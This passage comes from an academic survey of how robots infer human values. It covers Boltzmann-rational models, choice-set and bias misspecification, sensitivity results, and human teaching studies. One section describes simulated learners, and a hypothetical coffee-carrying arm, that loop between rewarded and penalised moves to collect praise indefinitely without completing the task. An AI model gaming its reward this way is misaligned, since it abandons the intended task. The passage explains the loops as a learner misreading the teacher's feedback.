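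Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from a human model before the robot draws a wrong conclusion. Their robot has unlimited data and looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the human model were true. They call the model *robust* to a departure if the reward function the robot finds is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

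The model of exact optimality is not robust to any departure in either sense. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the robot identifies the best policies whenever the person's most frequent action in each situation is also the best one, however the person divides the remaining choices. The theorem also requires that the person takes every action at least occasionally, though Skalse and Abate expect that most algorithms could work without this condition. For the robot to get the whole ranking right, the person has to follow the Boltzmann formula, but the robot can be wrong about β.

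The difference matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose a person likes path A best, then B, then C. They take A on 60% of trips, C on 30% and B on 10%, because B requires an awkward reach. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational will correctly learn that A is best, but it will also conclude that C is better than B. It will serve the person well while A is available, but if A is blocked, it will choose C even though the person prefers B.

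None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Ann, for example, plans with the wrong probability of a spill, while the robot assumes she uses the correct one.

A person can make many mistakes without misleading a Boltzmann robot about what is best, as long as the mistakes are scattered. Problems arise when something makes the person choose the same wrong option most of the time.

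### Options the person never had

The Boltzmann formula compares what a person did with every option in the robot's choice set. In the earlier example, a person carried the cup over the laptop once, and a robot with β = 1 became 86% sure that they didn't mind. Now suppose the person has a tremor and can't hold the cup steady long enough to take the detour. They would take the short path with probability 1 whether or not they minded, so the demonstration carries no information about their preference and the odds should stay even. At even odds, the arm takes the detour. A robot that doesn't know about the tremor carries the coffee over the laptop instead, and more demonstrations make it more confident, reaching 99.6% after three.

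*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) named and classified this kind of error. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

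In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose the tremor leaves the person two options, the straight path and a wobbling one that costs 1.5 and crosses the laptop twice. The person minds the laptop, so they choose the straight path, which costs them 4 instead of 7.5. The robot, however, believes that they chose between the straight path and the detour. It also considers a third possibility about the person, that they like having coffee over the laptop and gain 3 from each crossing. If it starts with equal probabilities and β = 1, it ends up with the figures in the middle column:

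| What the robot considers | Choice set: straight path and detour | Choice set: straight path, detour and wobbling path |
|---|---|---|
| The person likes coffee over the laptop | 53.6% | 10.8% |
| The person does not care | 39.9% | 72.3% |
| The person minds | 6.5% | 16.9% |

With the smaller choice set, the straight path crosses the laptop the most, so the robot infers that a person who chooses it wants to cross. Adding the wobbling path weakens this inference, because someone who liked crossing would probably have chosen that path instead. The robot is still wrong, but it no longer infers that the person most likely wants the coffee carried over the laptop.

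Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grid worlds, where a person had to reach a goal worth a reward of 2 and might want to avoid lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, in 24 cases for each type of error. The median loss was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. The average loss was also close to zero when the best path was available to the person. When it wasn't, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set included everything the person could do. If the robot's set left out some of the person's options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

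Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward a large choice set. The table supports this, but a large choice set doesn't protect the person who could only take the short path, because the robot's mistake there was to include an option that the person didn't have. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their choice sets at random, so their averages don't predict how often real people's limitations would cause serious errors. The robot lost 0.67 in their one test with a realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stayed away from the lava would have been better.

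### Biases the robot knows about, and biases it does not

People can also have every option available and still choose badly in a predictable way. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several such biases by altering the *Bellman equation*, the standard rule for calculating a situation's value by adding the reward of the best next action to the discounted value of the situation that follows. Heavier discounting makes the simulated person short-sighted, and distorted probabilities make them optimistic or give them an illusion of control. The researchers set each simulated person's reward function, so they could measure how much probability the robot gave to it.

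In experiments in 20 small random environments, irrational people were sometimes better sources of information than rational ones, provided that the robot knew the bias. With 30 observed actions, every bias tested except a form of loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person, though many other strengths made learning harder. Mistakes can help because they can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A perfect maximiser will take the detour every time whether they mind the laptop a great deal or just enough to avoid it, so the robot can't tell how much they care. If someone makes more mistakes when less is at stake, the robot can infer this from how often they take the detour.

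A simulated driving task shows the same effect. The robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of preferred speed, so the robot gave the correct reward function a probability of about 25%, the same as a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the probability rose to about 50%.

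The benefit disappears if the robot doesn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had a robot treat the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a distant one lay beyond their planning horizon. The robot assumed they had considered both, so it concluded that the nearby reward was worth at least nearly as much as the distant one. In the random environments, using the wrong model did far more damage than changing which bias the person had.

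But the model didn't need to be exact. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength still learned more than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These results are encouraging for building better human models, but they come entirely from simulations in which each person had a single bias of constant strength. Chan and colleagues used simulations because, as they point out, researchers don't know real people's true reward functions and so can't tell whether the robot has found them.

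### How reliable to assume people are

The theorem that the Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly with the wrong β assumes unlimited data. When a robot has seen only one or two trips, β affects how much it trusts them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that with limited data, overestimating β is usually worse than underestimating it. If the person chooses perfectly, their true reward function remains among the best explanations at any β. If they make a mistake, the probability of that mistake under their true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. A high β therefore makes the robot overconfident, and it treats mistakes as strong evidence of what the person wants.

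At the coffee table, suppose someone who minds the laptop carries the cup over it once by mistake. The robot started at even odds, and the arm goes round whenever it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the person minds. After the mistake, the estimates are:

| β | Chance that the person minds, according to the robot | Path the arm takes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | over the laptop |
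| 1 | 14% | over the laptop |
| 0.2 | 42% | round the laptop |

Only the robot with the low β still protects the laptop, but it learns more slowly. Someone who really doesn't mind the short path has to demonstrate it three times before this robot will take it, whereas the other two need one demonstration.

A low β is a safe default only if the robot's initial behaviour is safe, because it keeps the robot close to its initial beliefs. Here, the arm starts out taking the detour, so slow learning protects the laptop. If the designer had started it off believing that few people mind, slow learning would have kept it going over the laptop for longer. A low β also doesn't help much against a mistake that the person always makes. In the tremor case, a robot with β = 0.2 goes over the laptop after three demonstrations, and after ten it is 96% sure that the person doesn't mind.

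Underestimating β can also do harm. A robot that chooses its own questions uses β to predict which type of feedback will be most informative. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was nearly random when demonstrating (β = 0.1) but careful when comparing two paths (β = 10). When the robot assumed β = 1 for both, it undervalued comparisons and chose its questions badly. They also found that even when people are equally reliable at all types of feedback, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β, because a good comparison excludes the many uninformative paths that an erratic demonstrator might show.

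One recommendation is to measure β instead of guessing it. The robot gives the person a known goal, asks them to give feedback as if the goal were their own, and finds the β that best fits the answers. In simulation, a fitted β improved on the default of 1 for very noisy people, for short-sighted people and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimistic people. At some strengths of that bias, their behaviour didn't resemble Boltzmann noise for any reward function. Even where fitting helped, a robot given the person's actual bias often did much better.

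Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The sample was very small, and the method requires people to act convincingly on a goal that isn't their own.

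### Mistaking a performer for a teacher

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person *literal* if they just pursue their objective, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to teach a literal robot what the objective is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

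This follows from the definitions. When a literal person works with a literal robot, the robot's assumption about the person is correct. If the robot switches to the pedagogic interpretation, its assumption becomes false, so the result cannot improve. If the person starts to teach instead, they teach in the way that works best for a literal robot, so the result cannot get worse.

The pedagogic interpretation could easily fail in Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where the pragmatic robot ruled out salad because the cook did nothing. If a real cook had only paused to look for an ingredient, that robot would have started on the wrong dish, while a literal robot would have inferred nothing from the pause.

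So a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has a reason to choose the literal interpretation, which protects against the worse mismatch. But the pragmatic robot did far better when the simulated cook was teaching and wasn't too erratic.

### Whether small errors stay small

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the main defence of imperfect models in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But they first prove that in any task with continuous actions, for any human model and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues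 argue that real biases are unlikely to change behaviour in this way.

They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the learned values grows no faster than the error in the model:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by how far its predicted probabilities differ from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour responds to values. If people with different values behave almost identically, c is small and the bound is weak. The main condition is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

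Their experiments fit the optimistic result. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, they gave simulated people false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the learned reward. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and gradually moved the robot's human model from near-perfect play toward that policy. As the model became more like the players, the robot got better at estimating where they were trying to land. This is good evidence that partial improvements to a human model can help a robot learn what people want. But the robot had to learn only one number, the position of the landing pad, and a robot that had to weigh many features could go wrong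 in more ways.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions by their raw values, so two functions with tiny values can count as close even if they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores scale and compares the rankings, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

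They prove that, by this measure, no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann-rational model, can guarantee a small error when the person's behaviour differs slightly from the model's predictions. The guarantee fails when preferences are faint. If two paths differ in reward by 0.01 and β is 1, the person takes the better one 50.25% of the time. A slight habit of moving to the left could make the worse path the more frequent choice, and the robot would learn the opposite preference. This hardly matters to the person at the table, who barely cares which path the arm takes, but the measure counts it as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preference is.

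Their result about the discount factor is harder to dismiss. In 2023, they had assumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. They now prove that this isn't guaranteed. However small the mistake in the discount factor, the error reaches 0.5 for some reward functions, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees between two arrows, where 90 degrees would mean that they were unrelated. The proof uses a reward function with a bonus for arriving somewhere and a penalty for leaving, balanced so that they have no effect on behaviour at the person's discount factor. At a slightly different discount factor, they no longer cancel exactly. The bonus and penalty can be as large as one likes, so the remainder can outweigh everything the person really cares about. A similar argument applies to small mistakes about how actions affect the world.

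These are worst cases, and they require a robot that can represent such bonuses. An arm that scores paths only by their length and distance from the laptop mostly can't. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions the robot considers may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the person's true values are still among them. This arm will misinterpret a person who is steering around a sleeping cat, even if its discount factor is accurate.

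## How people choose and teach in practice

Experiments with people show which departures from the rational human model are random mistakes and which are systematic. A lower β can account for random mistakes, but no sensible value of β describes systematic departures, in which a person consistently favors an option other than the best one.

### Cautious drivers and stable towers

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would pay a late fine if they stopped, or $500 if they accelerated and the light turned red. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better bet, but most people stopped, both with an eight-second time limit and without one. The study can't isolate the effect of time pressure because everyone answered the timed questions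 first.

In another task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. Ten people who worked with the real arm built it in 75% of trials, even though the researchers had encouraged them to earn as many points as they could.

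The Boltzmann formula can't produce this pattern. At β = 0, it predicts that people choose each tower half the time, and at any higher value it predicts that they choose the unstable tower more than half the time. A negative β would fit the tower choices, but it would predict that people usually choose the worse option even when the other is far better. In driving questions where one option was far better, people chose it in 93% of trials.

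Kwon and colleagues replaced the expected reward with a formula from *cumulative prospect theory*, a model in behavioural economics of how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β · Σ πᵢ · v(Rᵢ))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes of a choice, and v(R) is how large a reward feels:

- v(R) = Rᵃ for gains
- v(R) = −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. Below 1, they make the step from 100 to 105 points feel smaller than the step from 0 to 5. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The weights πᵢ are perceived probabilities. If a choice brings a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise, the weight on the prize is

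w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

With c below 1, small probabilities look larger than they are and large ones look smaller.

If a = 0.88 and a person perceives the odds correctly (c = 1), the unstable tower feels worth 0.2 × 105^0.88 = 12.0 and the stable one 20^0.88 = 14.0, so the person prefers the stable tower. But if c = 0.61, the person treats the 20% chance as 26%, and the unstable tower feels worth 15.7, so the person prefers it instead. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated both 0.88 and 0.61 when they published the theory in 1992. So the theory doesn't predict caution by itself. Kwon and colleagues got the right prediction by fitting the parameters to people's choices, and they measured the model's accuracy on the same choices. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce.

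The laboratory experiment with ten people provides better evidence that the model is useful. When the arm used the Boltzmann model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, it kept out of their way. They finished sooner, and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

In both tasks the robot already knew the rewards and the odds. A robot that had to infer rewards from behaviour would face a harder problem. It could conclude from these choices that people value stable towers for their own sake. That might be correct, since avoiding a collapse isn't a mistake for someone who hates watching one.

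### Skilled people overlook options and differ in style

Gombolay's evidence that people do something other than what they say comes from *Why good thoughts block better ones*, a 2008 study of the *Einstellung effect*, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. In the task, described in Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, players had to reach checkmate as quickly as possible on a board that allowed both a well-known sequence and a faster one. Once they recognised the familiar sequence, they seemed unable to notice the faster one. When one bishop's position ruled out the familiar sequence, players found the faster one.

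Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, use recordings of players' eye movements to explain the result. Players' first idea kept drawing their attention to information that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. This finding is narrower than Gombolay's summary, because being wrong about where their attention went doesn't show that players would misdescribe their aims.

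For a robot modeling the player, the faster checkmate is an available move outside the player's choice set, like the cheaper peanuts the shopper never noticed. The error is systematic because the same familiar idea comes to mind each time. Asking the player wouldn't reveal it, since they would sincerely report having looked for something better.

The Einstellung effect has a limit, however. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave players problems in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it. So habit may lead a skilled teacher to show a robot a good solution instead of the best one, but it is less likely to make them show a terrible one.

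Skilled people also differ from each other. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people flying a simulated aircraft and used the logs to build an autopilot from decision trees. According to a later account, *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, three pilots each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulated Cessna. The researchers then used each pilot's own flights to build controllers for the elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps.

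A pilot's style is systematic, but it looks like noise when a robot pools it with other people's styles. If half the teachers steer coffee round the left of a laptop and half round the right, the average of their paths runs over the laptop. A robot that infers a reward function avoids this, because it can learn that both sides are acceptable. It may still mistake several careful people for one careless person and assume too low a β. Three pilots are too few to show how common such differences are. Later methods try to learn what teachers have in common and how each one differs.

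### Praise as a message

A robot can treat each "good" from its teacher as a reward and try to collect as many as possible, but teachers often mean something else. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal observed in the 2000s that people training a simulated kitchen robot used rewards to point out what it should do next. Mark Ho and colleagues reached a related conclusion in their 2019 paper, "People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements".

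In the study by Ho and colleagues, people tried to teach simulated learners to follow a trail across a grid of nine squares. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the learners often found loops in which the praise outweighed the criticism, so they could collect reward forever without finishing the task.

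The same thing could happen with the coffee. A person gives +1 whenever the arm moves away from the laptop and −0.5 whenever it moves toward it. An arm that maximises reward can move back and forth, gain 0.5 on each round trip and never deliver the cup. The person meant that one movement was right and the other wrong. Since the person isn't acting at random, a lower β wouldn't help, and more feedback of the same kind would only strengthen the loop.

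Chuang and colleagues looked for the type of learner that people teach best. They recruited 791 people online, kept the data of 749, and asked each to train three simulated dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started on the tile next to the door, so the teacher first had to reward it for walking away from home and later reverse that lesson. Some of the dogs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a score for every action in every place and updates it after each step:

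new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (feedback + γ · best score in the next place)

Here α sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0, the new score is almost entirely the teacher's latest feedback. With γ = 0.9, praise on one tile also raises the score of actions that lead to that tile, an effect that is harder for a teacher to predict.

An optimal teacher needs 11 steps on average, whatever the values of α and γ. People succeeded with about half of the dogs that had γ = 0 and less than a quarter of those with γ = 0.9. When they succeeded, they needed 21 to 25 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues infer that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond to the latest feedback.

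Treating feedback as communication wasn't enough to make the dogs easy to teach. Two other types treated it this way by tracking only the praise and criticism each action had received, and people trained just 26% to 33% of them. One type added up all past feedback and the other averaged it, so both may have been slow to unlearn the early lesson about walking away from home. The Q-learning dogs with α = 0.9 unlearned it quickly.

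Chuang and colleagues tested whether people's feedback was more than a fixed opinion about each action. For each participant, they simulated 1,000 dogs that received the same feedback the participant had given for each action on each tile, but in random order. None of the dogs learned the task, so the order of the feedback mattered. A model with one fixed score per action plus noise would not capture this. The result may not extend to other tasks, because this one required teachers to reverse their earlier feedback.

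### What people would like to do

Praise and criticism are only part of what people want to give a robot. In the free answers that they collected about two simulated robots, Hilpert and colleagues found five types of signal, each with its own role for the teacher:

- a judge approves or disapproves of what the robot did;
- a tutor tells it how to change its last attempt;
- an example shows it the right movement;
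- an information source describes the task or the room, for instance with a map of the furniture;
- an observer deliberately holds back, to let the robot manage alone or to test it.

The signals are part of a framework that Hilpert and colleagues call TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). A *trigger* is the behaviour that makes the person want to step in, an *objective* is what they hope to change, and a *strategy* is their overall plan. People judged some behaviour against the demands of the task and some against the robot's earlier attempts. Someone comparing attempts might praise a clumsy one in the first week because it is better than the last, then criticise an identical one a month later. A robot that treats the feedback as a score for each attempt would get two contradictory scores, even though the teacher was consistent.

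Most robots cannot interpret some of the strategies participants suggested. Some participants wanted to give the robot a sensor or a better gripper. Others wanted to redesign the task, including one who wrote, "i wouldnt have that many vases." A person who moves the laptop off the table before the coffee arrives has expressed a clear preference, but a robot that learns only from pushes and praise will not detect it.

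The question "If you could, how would you help" invites ideas that nobody could carry out at home. Hilpert and colleagues see an advantage in having people only watch the robot, because people who teach a live robot adapt to its quirks, which hides what they would naturally do. The study is therefore good evidence about what people want from a teaching interface, but it has no data on the adapted behaviour that a robot in someone's home will mostly receive.

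### How the robot affects its teacher

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied people working with a real robot arm. Sixty people each supervised the arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could take hold of it at any time. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Its movements were efficient, *legible* (exaggerated so that an observer can guess the goal early) or misleading. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it followed a fixed programme.

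Wang and colleagues report that people intervened more readily with the competent arm than with the incompetent one. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent arm and leave it alone. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent arm's errors and 11.3% of the incompetent arm's. They also interfered with 9.8% of the trials in which the competent arm would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent arm. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

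But the published averages are inconsistent. The incompetent arm was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If people let 11.3% of those failures pass, they would have missed about five failures and left about 21 trials alone in total, so about a quarter of the uncorrected trials should have been failures. Wang and colleagues report 4.1%. For the competent arm, the same calculation gives 1%, but they report 7.1%. Swapping the labels of the two arms removes most of the discrepancy, giving 3.7% against the reported 4.1% and 8.6% against the reported 7.1%. A labelling error could therefore explain this, and would mean that people were more lenient with the competent arm, as the researchers originally expected.

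The direction of the effect is uncertain until someone checks the data, but the study suggests that a robot's past performance affects when people correct it. This departs systematically from the assumption that silence means approval, because the same silence can mean different things depending on how well the robot has been doing.

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was necessary. Losey and colleagues' method assumes that people weigh the result of a push against the effort it takes, and the study found some support for this. Corrections that took more effort were more precise, though the correlation was weak. The correlation was weaker when an incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved efficiently.

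A robot's failure can also change how its teachers see themselves. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hedlund and colleagues in which people who taught an incompetent robot lost trust in the robot and in their own ability to teach. Gombolay adds that some groups are more likely to blame themselves than the robot when it fails, and that people judge their competence as teachers by what they believe the robot thinks of them.

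Neither account shows that lower confidence made the teaching worse. If lower confidence does make teaching worse, one failure could affect many later inputs, which the standard formula assumes are independent. For example, a spill on Monday could make a teacher hesitant all week, and the robot could mistake the hesitation for a change in what the teacher wants.

### Hand-guiding, joystick and gestures

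The device also affects what a teacher can show. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating a task: moving the arm by hand, steering it with a joystick, and steering it with hand gestures in front of a sensor. Eight people aged 24 to 40 gave 168 demonstrations of three tasks on a test board. The robot replayed each one, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

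| Method | Putting a peg in a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

Hand-guiding was the fastest method for every task, and all eight participants found it the easiest. On a seven-point scale, they rated its mental demand at 1.7, against 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick required the least physical effort, which could matter more to a person with limited strength. It did best with the peg, which needed little gripper rotation. Two participants said they would prefer gestures in future.

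Most failures came from handling errors, such as a slipping grasp or a badly aligned probe, and rarely from misunderstanding the goal. Some of this variation is close to random. For instance, unstable hand tracking made the gesture paths noisy, which a robot can allow for with a lower β for gestures. The joystick had a systematic effect, because people had to break a movement into separate shifts and rotations, so their paths came out in segments. A robot that assumed they could have shown a smooth path might infer that they prefer stopping and starting. To avoid this, the robot would need a separate choice set for each device.

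The sample is small, and successful replay shows only that the robot could repeat a movement under the same conditions. The study didn't test whether the robot learned anything it could use on a different board.

### Errors in hand-written reward functions

Behaviour is awkward evidence of what people want, but even specialists find it hard to write a reward function by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers described the process behind eight publications, and in every case they had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained the car, and adjusted the weights or features until it drove acceptably.

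Serena Booth's *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents* (2023) describes typical errors people make when they write reward functions. Two of them, "overfitting and invalid task specifications", appear in the title of a paper she co-wrote that year. In overfitting, the designer tunes the reward to one learning algorithm. For example, if a weak planner keeps failing to route a robot's coffee around a laptop, the designer might keep raising the weight on avoiding the laptop. A better planner would then take a much wider detour than necessary. An invalid specification is a reward function whose best policy isn't what the designer wanted, even if an imperfect learner happens to behave well on it.

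Both errors are systematic, since the robot applies the same faulty numbers on every trip. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing how the reward function ranks paths with how an expert in the task ranks them, a check that doesn't depend on one robot's performance. This again raises the problem of interpreting a person's choices, but comparisons are among the easier choices to interpret.

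### Which departures should worry a designer

A departure is most dangerous when it repeats, costs the user a lot and gives no sign that anything is wrong. By that standard, the order is roughly this, with the most worrying at the top:

| Departure | Type | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and criticism meant as messages | systematic | whenever the robot tries to maximise them |
| Corrections that depend on the robot's record | systematic, direction uncertain | when the robot treats silence as approval |
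| Rewards tuned by trial and error | systematic | when the planner or the task changes |
| Options the person overlooks | systematic | when the best option is unfamiliar |
| Caution under risk | systematic | mainly when the options are close in value |
| Differences in style | systematic within a person | when the robot pools its teachers |
| Slips and noisy devices | mostly random | when the robot assumes too high a β |

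Caution under risk ranks low, although it has some of the clearest evidence. In the cup task, people who chose cautiously lost one point in 21 on average, and people seldom chose badly when more was at stake. The danger would be greater if a robot treated this caution as a lasting preference and applied it to a task where being cautious would lose more.

Misread praise ranks first because it can stop a robot from doing the task at all, but a designer who knows about it can change how the robot interprets feedback. Corrections that depend on the robot's past performance are harder to deal with, because a designer can't adjust for a bias whose direction is unknown, and this one may shift as the robot improves. The safest response for now is to treat a missing correction as weak evidence and to ask the person about anything important.

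## Whether a person's values form a utility function

The methods described so far assume that a person has a reward function that ranks any two outcomes and doesn't change while the robot learns it. If someone steers a robot arm badly, a robot with a good enough human model can infer what they wanted despite the error, but only if they wanted something definite. Someone who has no settled view about whether a robot should talk isn't making an error, and no value of β describes them.

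### What utility theory requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that people act as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function if their preferences meet four conditions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out these conditions and argue that real people don't always meet them:

- *Completeness*: the person can rank any two outcomes, or call them equally good. The same goes for gambles over outcomes.
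- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice also prefers coffee to juice.
- *Continuity*: preferences change smoothly with probabilities. Someone who would refuse even the tiniest risk of a scald to get coffee instead of tea violates this.
- *Independence*: if someone prefers coffee to tea, they still do when both choices carry the same 10% chance that the robot breaks down and brings nothing.

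The usual reward function requires more than this. It scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so anything that matters to the person must be part of the present state. For example, whether the robot is keeping a promise depends on what it said earlier, so the present state must include a record of the promise.

### Fast, silent, but not both

Suppose a woman tells an engineer that she prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones. The engineer awards one point for speed and one for silence. The robot that results is fast and silent, and she hates it, because it keeps appearing behind her without warning. Her preferences sound contradictory, but an ordinary reward function can represent them:

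| Robot | Speed and silence scored separately | With 3 points off for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and talkative | 1 | 1 |
| Slow and silent | 1 | 1 |
| Slow and talkative | 0 | 0 |
| Fast and silent | 2 | −1 |

A person may want a robot to be fast when it talks and silent when it is slow. This example counts against utility functions that only add up separate features, but not against utility functions in general. A utility function can include a penalty for being slow and talking at the same time, though the number of possible penalties grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights if they don't interact, but they form 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations.

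She might also accept a fast, silent robot that had announced itself a minute earlier. A reward that depends only on the present state can't express this unless the engineer adds a memory of the announcement to the state. For preferences like this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend *reward machines*, which keep track of relevant past events.

Extra features don't help if the person has no complete ranking of the options. Suppose she has to choose between the two robots with one point each. She enjoys the company of one and the calm of the other, and can't say which is better. If she valued them exactly equally, a small bonus would decide her choice. If the talkative robot's delivery came with a biscuit worth half a point, a Boltzmann model with β = 3 would predict that she chooses that robot 82% of the time. If she remains as undecided as before, she neither prefers one robot nor values them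 equally, which violates completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite empirical studies that found incomplete preferences in real people.

Transitivity can fail if she compares different pairs on different grounds. Robot A takes 20 seconds and chats all the way, B takes 25 seconds and says a few words, and C takes 30 seconds in silence. She doesn't notice a five-second difference, so she chooses the quieter robot when comparing A with B and B with C. She does notice a ten-second difference, so she chooses A over C because it is faster. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. If she is asked each question equally often and always gives the same answer to it, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the three robots equal scores. A robot relying on this model concludes that she doesn't care which one she gets, even though she has a clear preference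 within each pair.

The standard objection to such cycles in decision theory is the *money pump*. Someone could charge her a little for each swap, from A to B to C and back to A, until she has the option she started with and less money. There is a similar argument against preferential gaps, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with recent work that rejects it. A person with gaps can avoid the losses by never accepting an option worse than one they turned down earlier. So a robot has some reason to point out a cycle to its user, but much less reason to fill a gap in her preferences.

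### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a ranking leaves out why the person prefers one thing to another. The woman dislikes the fast, silent robot because it startles her. A robot that knew this could try a soft chime or approach from the front, neither of which appears in the table of scores. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a robot that learns only the preferences will generalise badly to new situations.

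Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options by separate standards, such as calm, company and promptness. They then *commensurate* these judgements, weighing them against each other in the present context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they *decide*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in the objection that calm and company are just more features for the reward function, but point out that some standards are hard to reduce to anything a sensor measures. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, the robot has to work out what the person was trying to do. Their paper presents the model as a research programme and does not test it on people's decisions.

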